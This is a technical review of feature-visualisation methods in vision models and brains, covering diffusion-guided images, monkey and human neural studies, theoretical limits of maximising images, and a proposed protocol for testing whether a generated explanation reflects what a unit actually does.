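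Speed would help with such a check, because electrodes can't record from a single neuron for long. EGG took 46 seconds per image, while gradient ascent took 219 seconds on the same consumer graphics card. Much of the difference is probably due to the number of steps, since EGG used 50 or 100 and gradient ascent used 1,000.

### Object and texture generators in living monkeys

*Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* describes experiments on real neurons that used two different image generators as the prior, both older than diffusion models. BigGAN produces photorealistic objects, while DeePSim produces patterns and textures that rarely form a whole object. When the researchers used each generator to reproduce random photographs, DeePSim came much closer, while BigGAN tended to produce an object whatever the target was.

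In each session, the researchers recorded from one site in one of two macaques, usually capturing a single neuron or a small cluster. The monkey saw images from both generators in random order, each for a tenth of a second. After every round, a search algorithm used the firing rates to choose new inputs for each generator separately. The researchers counted a search as successful if the firing rate rose significantly above its level in the first two rounds.

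| Brain area | Successful searches with objects | Successful searches with textures |
|---|---|---|
| V1, the first cortical stage | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| V4, an intermediate stage | 20 of 38 | 37 of 38 |
| PIT, a later stage | 65 of 106 | 67 of 106 |

In V1, the other generator succeeded in all ten sessions and the object generator in none, so a researcher using only the object generator would have learned almost nothing about this area. Ten sessions is a small sample, but the difference is hard to dismiss. V1 units respond largely to small, simple patterns such as oriented edges, and a generator that always produces whole objects apparently can't arrange those patterns freely enough. In PIT, the two generators were about equally successful, and where both searches succeeded, they reached the same average firing rate.

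Images that produced equal firing rates could look very different. For one PIT site, the texture search ended with a brown curved surface, and the object search ended with a bird-like creature on grass, its neck curved in a similar way. The curve most likely came from the neurons, and the bird and grass from BigGAN, though someone who saw only the second image would probably have called the site a bird detector.

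To see whether this was typical, *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* estimated which region of each image best predicted the firing rate. The regions for the two generators overlapped more when they came from the same site (a median correlation of 0.13) than when they came from different sites (0.004). Whole images from the same site were also slightly more alike (a feature similarity of 0.414, against 0.397 for different sites). Both differences are statistically significant but small. They support the idea of a shared local pattern, but also mean that most of what a viewer sees depends on the generator.

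The researchers point out that BigGAN and DeePSim differ in architecture, training and the number of inputs to search, as well as in the images they produce. We therefore can't attribute the result purely to the difference between objects and textures. A general difficulty in steering BigGAN can't explain the whole pattern either, because the same search settings worked well for objects in PIT and badly in V1.

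In the image classifiers that the researchers tested, unlike in the monkeys, the texture generator reached higher activations at every layer, including the final one that names the object. If DINOv3 is similar, a photographic prior may limit the activation of many of its features, not only the early ones. Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on features from an earlier layer, layer 5, and its QualiCLIP score of 0.719 was the highest of the three layers they tested. That score doesn't answer the question, because when a feature needs only a small patch of the image, the diffusion model can make an attractive photograph out of the rest.

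### Guided images and the human brain

In *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (BrainDiVE), Luo, Wehbe and colleagues (2023) used brain scans to train a model that predicts how strongly each part of a person's higher visual cortex responds to a photograph, then used the model's gradient to guide Stable Diffusion. They left the text prompt empty so only the predicted brain response steered the image.

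They targeted regions that prefer faces, places, bodies, words or food, and used a version of CLIP to sort the generated images into those five categories. On average, 77% of the top generated images for one participant and 79% for another matched the region's known preference. For the photographs that had produced the strongest responses in the scanner, the figures were 53% and 64%.

This check is sensible because earlier research had independently established the right answers. But the brain model and the classifier both relied on versions of CLIP, so they may share some errors. The 20% baseline came from the full collection of photographs that participants had seen. Unguided images from Stable Diffusion would have been a better baseline for this question, because they would show how often the model generates places or food on its own.

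Comparing two brain regions avoids the problem of the missing baseline. The occipital face area (OFA) and the fusiform face area (FFA) both respond to faces, and Luo and colleagues generated a set of images for each. People then judged which set contained more of certain features. For one participant's brain, they chose the OFA set as having more abstract shapes and lines in 80% of judgements and the FFA set in 6%. Both sets came from the same diffusion model, so the difference must come from the brain model.

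Among real photographs for the same participant, the split was 24% to 21%. The guided images may isolate a difference that is hard to see in busy photographs, or they may exaggerate a minor difference in the brain model. Only new scans can determine which explanation is right.

*Generative modeling tools for characterizing human higher visual cortex* (Henderson, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes scans of people viewing BrainDiVE images. It reports robust, specific responses in the targeted regions, including different responses in the OFA and the FFA. This goes further than the EGG study because the images produced the responses in brains and not just in a model of them. However, the paper is a conference abstract without effect sizes, and it tests whole images, so it can't show which parts of a picture produced the response.

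Methods with a weaker image prior give some clues about which parts of a picture come from the image model. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, the layout of the images changed with each restart, but facial features appeared every time the target was the FFA. Those features therefore probably affect the brain model's output, whereas Stable Diffusion may have added the hair, shoulders and background in a photographic image of a person. The two studies use different brain models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

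An image generator can also affect brain responses independently of the optimisation target. *NeuroVolve* (2025) generated one set of images targeting a high response and another targeting a low one, then compared brain responses to each set with responses to natural photographs. Both generated sets produced stronger responses than the photographs in V4 and other intermediate visual areas. In left V4, the effect was larger for the low set (t = 6.05) than for the high set (t = 2.97). Because the effect appears with both targets, it can't be a result of the target. The paper suggests that the bright colours and textures of the generated images may be the cause. With only the high set, this effect might have looked like successful optimisation.

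In *MindPilot*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) guide image generation with EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp. They treat the brain as a black box with no usable gradient. They generate images, score how closely the resulting EEG resembles a target, fit a simple model to the scores, and use that model to guide the next images. Most of the experiments replace the person with a network that predicts EEG from images. Its predictions have a correlation of about 0.34 with real recordings. People took part in two further tests. One used their EEG to find a picture they had in mind, and the other used their own ratings of emotion.

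The EEG target determines little of the picture, so the image generator must supply most of the content, however well the loop works. When Li and colleagues compared the similarity of images with the similarity of their EEG features, the correlation was 0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation. MindPilot shows that noisy feedback can improve a match, but it is little help in finding out what a particular unit prefers.

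### Several image models and an unguided control

The most informative of these experiments changed one source of the picture and kept the other fixed. Researchers could do the same for any unit in a vision model by generating guided images with several image models, along with a matching set of unguided images from each.

The unguided set makes it possible to divide out the image model's habits. If every image of kind A gives the unit an activation of s_A and every image of kind B gives it s_B, the tilted distribution satisfies

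[q(A)/q(B)] ÷ [p(A)/p(B)] = exp(β(s_A − s_B)).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on how common either kind is under p. In the earlier example of human and dog faces, there are 50 dogs for every human without guidance and about 18 in the guided gallery at β = 1. Guidance therefore made humans 2.7 times as common relative to dogs, which shows that the feature responds more strongly to human faces. Without the unguided ratio for comparison, the guided gallery would suggest a dog detector.

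EnergyDPS only approximates the tilt, so the ratio would also be approximate, and activations vary among real images of the same kind. Repeating the comparison with other image models would show how reliable it is. Reasonable choices would be a general model trained on ImageNet, Stable Diffusion with an empty prompt, and a model of faces. The images from each model should produce similar activations, and people who don't know which set is which should count what the images contain. Content that guidance makes more common with every model is likely to affect the unit's activation, while content that appears with only one model probably comes from that model.

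Guiding the same image model with a few unrelated units would also help. Anything that becomes more common in the images for all of them, such as brighter colours, is a side effect of guidance.

None of this would uncover the unnatural pattern from the start of this section, because it would be missing from both the guided and unguided sets, and photographic models trained on similar data would all miss it. Finding it takes a method with a weak prior, such as MACO. If MACO activates the unit far more than any of the photographic models can, this suggests that those models are leaving something out. Real photographs are a useful check in the other direction. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* compares optimised images for V4 neurons with the natural images that activate them most, and similar curves, textures and colour combinations appear in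 both.

At 96 seconds per image, generating 200 guided images for one feature would take a little over five hours on an H100 with each image model. The unguided images would only need to be generated once, because they can be reused for every feature. For feature 81, Zhou and colleagues have already generated 2,000 unguided and 2,000 guided images, but so far have only measured the distance between the two sets. Counting what appears in these images would take a few people a day or two.

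## Whether an activating image shows how the unit works

Suppose the gallery for a unit shows birds on branches. The images activate the unit strongly, and several image models produce the same birds. Someone who concludes that the unit is a bird detector is making three separate claims:

- **Activation:** the images activate the unit.
- **Cause:** the birds activate it, rather than something else in the images.
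- **Use:** later layers of the network rely on the unit's response to birds.

Guided sampling by itself supports only the claim about activation, which the researcher can confirm by running the finished images through the network.

An activating image can't establish what causes the unit to activate, because the tilted distribution depends on the unit only through its activations on ordinary images. Suppose one unit responds to beaks and another to feathers. If beaks and feathers always appeared together, the two units could have identical activations on every ordinary image, and therefore identical tilted distributions. The sampler follows a gradient that contains some information about causes, but that gradient also passes through the diffusion model, so a push towards a beak becomes a push towards whatever usually appears with one.

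The images give even less support to a claim about how the network uses the unit, because the gradient runs from the unit back to the pixels and never passes through the later layers. A researcher could delete every layer of DINOv3 after the one under study, and EnergyDPS would produce the same images. For an SAE feature, the activation comes from the encoder matrix W_E, while the feature's row in the decoder matrix W_D determines what changes in the layer when someone turns the feature up or down. Replacing that row with random numbers after training would leave the gallery unchanged.

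Zhou and colleagues describe concept labels such as "heart-shaped" and "wing-like" as summaries to guide the reader, not as the correct names of the features.

### How a network processes synthetic images

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether synthetic images activate a unit in the same way as photographs. It studied the output units of Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet) because each stands for a known class. If a synthetic image for "cat" works like a photograph of a cat, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers, such as those that respond to paws.

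The synthetic images came from the pixel-optimisation method in *Feature Visualization*. At every layer, the researchers compared the activations produced by pairs of images, using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two images order the units from least to most active. They did this for two photographs of the same class (r_same), two photographs of different classes (r_diff), and a photograph paired with the synthetic image for its class (r_syn). They then rescaled the results:

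similarity = (r_syn − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff).

The value is 1 if the synthetic image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

The similarity was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network. In these layers, a photograph of a cat was about as similar to the synthetic cat as to a photograph of a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

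Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. They accept that synthetic images may differ from photographs in low-level details, but the network also processed the two differently in layers that respond to parts of objects. The rise in similarity near the end of the network is weak evidence that it processes both in the same way, because the optimiser was directly raising the output and the last few layers had to contain activations that produced it.

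The experiment is good evidence that these images have unusual effects inside the network, but the measure is rather crude because it counts every unit in a layer, including those with no influence on the "cat" output. Photographs of cats also share sofas and carpets, which raises the benchmark, so a good synthetic cat on a plain background would score lower for lacking them. Comparing only the units that contribute most to the output would be fairer. The researchers say that failing the check is a reason to distrust a method, but passing it doesn't prove that the method is reliable.

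They also show that someone with access to a network can alter it to make its synthetic images misleading while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

### What the maximum reveals about a unit

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what someone could learn from a perfect maximising image. They supposed that this person has the images that produce the unit's highest and lowest possible activations, knows both activations, and must predict the unit's activation on a new image.

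A reader who always guesses the midpoint between the two extremes is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for many kinds of function, no strategy can guarantee a smaller error. For any strategy and any unit, there is another unit of the same kind, with the same extremes, for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range on some image. The reader can't even be sure of telling whether the activation on a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

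This holds for neural networks in general, for networks trained in the usual way to minimise error, and for functions that can only rise as their inputs rise. The few exceptions include constant functions and linear functions of a single variable. A known limit on how steeply the function can change also helps determine which extreme is closer, but only if the limit is small.

Linear functions of two variables already cause trouble. Suppose an image contains some amount of bird and some amount of branch, each between 0 and 1, and the unit's activation is

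s = w · bird + (1 − w) · branch,

where w is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The maximising image always contains a bird and a branch, and the minimising image contains neither. Their activations are always 1 and 0. A bird without a branch gives an activation of w, which could be 0.99 or 0.01. The unit could therefore be almost purely a bird detector or almost purely a branch detector, and the extremes would look the same. A single photograph of a bird against an empty sky would settle the matter.

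The theorem is about guarantees, so it covers the worst-case unit that fits the evidence. Units in trained networks may be far from that worst case, and people who saw galleries predicted extreme activations well above chance. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, which seems right given both results.

### Whether the problems carry over to a natural-image prior

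The theorem doesn't apply directly to a tilted distribution, because a distribution contains far more information than its extremes. In the bird and branch example, if β is known, w can be recovered by comparing how often lone birds and lone branches appear in guided and unguided images. This is an advantage of the distributional approach over finding a single best image.

Viewers usually see only a few samples. If windows make up 5% of the tilted distribution for a unit that mostly responds to faces, a gallery of four images will contain no windows about 81% of the time. More samples would help with windows, but not with images that the prior almost never produces. If the prior never produced a bird without a branch, no number of samples would reveal w.

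Only testing can show whether guided images would pass the layer-by-layer check. Geirhos and colleagues recommend running it on every new visualisation method, but Zhou and colleagues don't report doing so.

The nearest available evidence comes from *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which uses no image generator. Its method starts from a photograph x₀ rather than from noise, and searches for the image x that maximises

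s(x) − λ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖,

where f gives the activations of an early layer. The second term keeps the network's internal response close to its response to the original photograph. Both terms are averages over random crops.

The researchers repeated the check for output classes, using Pearson correlation. Conventional visualisations again did badly, but the altered photographs were, on average, more similar to natural images of the class than those images were to each other. Without the penalty, the altered photographs became more like conventional visualisations. With a very strong penalty, they matched natural images well in early layers but less well in later ones.

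So an image optimised for a unit can pass the check. But *Feature Accentuation* makes this easier by starting from a photograph and penalising changes in an internal layer, and EnergyDPS does neither. *Feature Accentuation* also overstates the result by calling it "super-natural". A very typical image can easily score higher than real ones on this measure, just as an average face resembles most faces more closely than two random faces resemble each other.

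An image can activate a unit without showing how the unit works. In one example, the researchers altered a photograph of an iguana to raise the outputs that the photograph suppressed most, including "school bus", and bus-like details appeared. A viewer might wrongly conclude that the network had detected something like a bus in the original photograph. The researchers therefore add a mask that shows which parts of the original contributed to the output.

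EnergyDPS images would probably do better on the check than images optimised from noise, simply because they look more like photographs. To test this, researchers could replace "same class" with photographs that activate the feature and "different class" with photographs that don't. They should also include unguided samples, in case the network processes all diffusion images slightly differently from photographs. Zhou and colleagues have already generated images for feature 81, so they would only need to run these and the comparison photographs through the network and record the activations in earlier layers.

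### Where a feature is active and what activates it

Real photographs can also mislead viewers about causes, because the part of an image where a feature is active may not be the part that activates it. In a vision transformer, attention brings information from other patches into each patch's representation. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a feature in CLIP's image encoder that they named "Despair". It was most active on an empty patch of floor, but it was responding to spilled pills elsewhere in the photograph, and only when a frowning face was also present.

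Their method, Causal Feature Explanation, works backwards from the feature's activation through the SAE encoder and the transformer, dividing credit for the activation among the image patches. They tried several ways of dividing it, including plain gradients. The best was AttnLRP, which uses special rules for passing credit through attention.

To test the rankings, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and inserted patches of the original photograph one at a time, beginning with the patch ranked most important. A good ranking should restore the feature's activation quickly. Ranking patches by credit restored it much faster than ranking them by activation, across the layers they tested. Ranking by credit even helped modestly with features that were active in the expected place. The researchers plot these results but don't give numbers for the size of the advantage.

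They also inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand. Mismatches were rare before layer 9, and the few they found involved features active only on the class token, an extra token that summarises the whole image and has no location in it. The share of features with a clear mismatch peaked at about 14% in layer 22, so the abstract's claim that the two kinds of map "frequently diverge" seems overstated. The mismatched features in later layers tended to represent abstract or combined concepts, such as "knight in armour", and these are probably among the hardest to understand from a gallery.

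The insertion tests are evidence about causes because they change the input and measure how the feature responds. However, a few patches on a blank background look nothing like the images the network learned from. The tests also identify a region rather than a concept. The pills could matter because of their shape, colour or the way they are scattered.

The 14% figure may not apply to the version of DINOv3 that Zhou and colleagues studied, because that network is convolutional and spreads information between neighbouring positions instead of through attention. But researchers could use a similar method to trace the credit in each EnergyDPS image, which would add little to the time needed to generate it. If nearly all the credit fell on the bird, that would be useful evidence against the branch.

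### Changing a feature and reconstructing the image

Gu and colleagues change the feature instead of the photograph. They worked with two vision encoders, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. For a patch with representation h, they scale the activation z of one SAE feature by a factor γ:

h′ = h + (γ − 1) · z · w,

where w is the feature's decoder direction. Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, and values above 1 strengthen it. The rest of h stays as it was, including anything the SAE failed to capture. This matters because SAEs are imperfect. Zhou and colleagues, for example, trained their transcoder until it explained 85% of the variance in the layer, so replacing the whole representation with its reconstruction would also discard most of the remaining 15%.

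Gu and colleagues edit only the patches that account for most of the feature's activation. They then run the encoder's final layer and turn the result into an image with a separately trained decoder that isn't a diffusion model. In one example, photographs with high and low activations suggested that a feature responded to pale tail feathers, but it could also have responded to the tail's pose or to birds in flight. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter, which supports the colour explanation.

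To see how much the reconstructions help, they gave GPT-5.6-Terra different kinds of evidence and asked it to choose the photograph that activates a feature more. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for DINOv3. NABirds and CUB contain bird species, and Cars contains car models.

| Evidence | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
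| Top images | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top images and reconstructions | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Top images and low-activation images | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

When the model already had both kinds of photograph, adding reconstructions improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and encoder, but by less than two points each time. Low-activation photographs helped much more, adding about six points on each of the three specialised datasets. This suggests that an easy way to improve EnergyDPS galleries is to show images that don't activate the feature next to those that do. The diffusion model's unguided samples could supply the non-activating images.

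The interventions were not very reliable. When the researchers turned a patch feature up or down, the measured response moved in the intended direction 64.4% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. The figure was 87.0% for class token features, which they changed indirectly through combinations of patch features. The decoder is also a learned image model, so, like a diffusion model, it can add content of its own.

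A reconstruction shows what the decoder generates when the feature is stronger. This is evidence about what the feature represents, but it doesn't show which parts of a photograph activate the feature or whether a prediction depends on it. The class-token experiment comes closer to testing how the model uses its features. Changing a group of at least 32 patch features, chosen by their estimated influence, altered the target feature with fewer side effects than following the gradient directly. The final layer evidently responds to those patch features as a group, but the experiment doesn't establish what each one contributes.

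### Whether discovery scores predict the effect of an intervention

Researchers often look for sparse autoencoder features whose activations rise and fall with some behaviour, then change those features in the hope of changing the behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) measured how poorly a feature's association with an outcome can predict the effect of changing that feature. The study covered only language models (GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1).

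In a small example from the paper, two quantities inside a network always have the same value, but the output depends on only one of them. The output is perfectly correlated with both, yet changing the other one has no effect. Guo and colleagues prove a more general result. If an intervention moves the network's activations in a direction in which they never vary in the data, the data are compatible with an effect of any size, positive or negative, unless there is other information about how the network responds. This is the same problem as with the beaks and feathers, but in the layers after the unit.

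Gradients can supply the missing information. If F is the output, H the layer's activations and Δ the change made to them, the average effect is approximately

E[Δ · ∇F(H)].

The researchers tested this by ablating single features, setting their activations to zero. Among the ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. A linear probe, which predicts the output from a feature's activation, was right in only 17% to 35%. The probe read only the final position in the text, where many features were never active, and the researchers counted a prediction of no change as wrong, so the low score doesn't mean that the probe usually predicted the wrong direction.

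In one case, Gemma 2 was completing the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature with the highest discovery score barely changed the probability of "Turkish", whereas ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. The researchers chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

The percentages may differ in vision models, but the argument doesn't depend on language. A gallery is even weaker evidence of use than a discovery score, because the score at least depends on the output. The gradient method should also transfer easily. One backward pass per image would estimate the effect of ablating every feature in a layer. The estimate is most accurate for small changes, and in the language models it became unreliable for most features when the researchers pushed them to five times their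 highest observed activation. Important cases therefore still need a real ablation.

### A protocol for testing a generated explanation

A gallery can provide the hypothesis for a direct test, which would have four steps:

1. **Name the concept.** People who have seen only the gallery write down what they think activates the unit, along with the most plausible alternative. Here, these would be a bird and a branch.
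2. **Edit real photographs.** The researchers take photographs that neither the image model nor the SAE saw in training. They add the concept where it is absent and remove it where it is present. They make similar edits to the alternative as a control.
3. **Measure the unit.** They compare its activation before and after each edit.
4. **Ablate the unit.** They remove its contribution to the layer, leave everything else unchanged, and measure the output on photographs with and without the concept. They repeat this with other units that are about equally active.

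Experiments should test both adding and removing a concept. Removing the pills would lower the activation of the "Despair" feature, but adding pills to a photograph without a frowning face would do nothing, which would suggest that the feature responds to a combination of concepts. The photographs should also cover a range of activations, as in the prediction tests on people.

The control edits matter because image-editing software often makes unintended changes, such as altering the lighting or the sharpness of the background. If removing a branch lowers the activation as much as removing a bird, the editing itself may have caused the drop.

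DINOv3 doesn't name classes, so researchers have to choose which output to measure. They could train a simple classifier on its final representation, but the result would apply only to that classifier's task. A feature for heart shapes, for example, might be useless for identifying birds but important for sorting greeting cards.

Even if birds activate the unit and ablating it changes the output, the output may depend on the unit's response to something else. To test this, the researchers could add a bird to a photograph while holding the unit at its original activation. Suppose adding the bird normally raises the classifier's probability of "bird" by 20 percentage points, but by only 15 when the unit is held fixed. The unit's response then accounts for five of the 20 points. If holding the unit fixed made no difference, its response might still be useful, because other units could have the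 same effect on the output.

Published work with diffusion models has completed only parts of this protocol. Zhou and colleagues had raters describe the concept they saw in each gallery, and measured how strongly the generated images activated the feature. They don't report adding a concept to real photographs, removing one from them, or ablating a feature. Carnemolla and colleagues added named cues to prompts and measured a classifier's decisions, but they used generated images. Augustin and colleagues did edit real photographs to make neuron counterfactuals, but they searched for any change that affected the neuron instead of testing a concept chosen beforehand.

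Running the network would take a negligible share of the time. Testing 100 features with 50 photographs each and four edits per photograph would require 20,000 edited images. At the speed of Zhou and colleagues' ImageNet scan, an H100 could measure the features on all of them in a little over a minute, and the ablations would take a few more minutes. Making the edits would take about 22 hours at four seconds each, and people would still need to check that the edits had changed only what they were supposed to.
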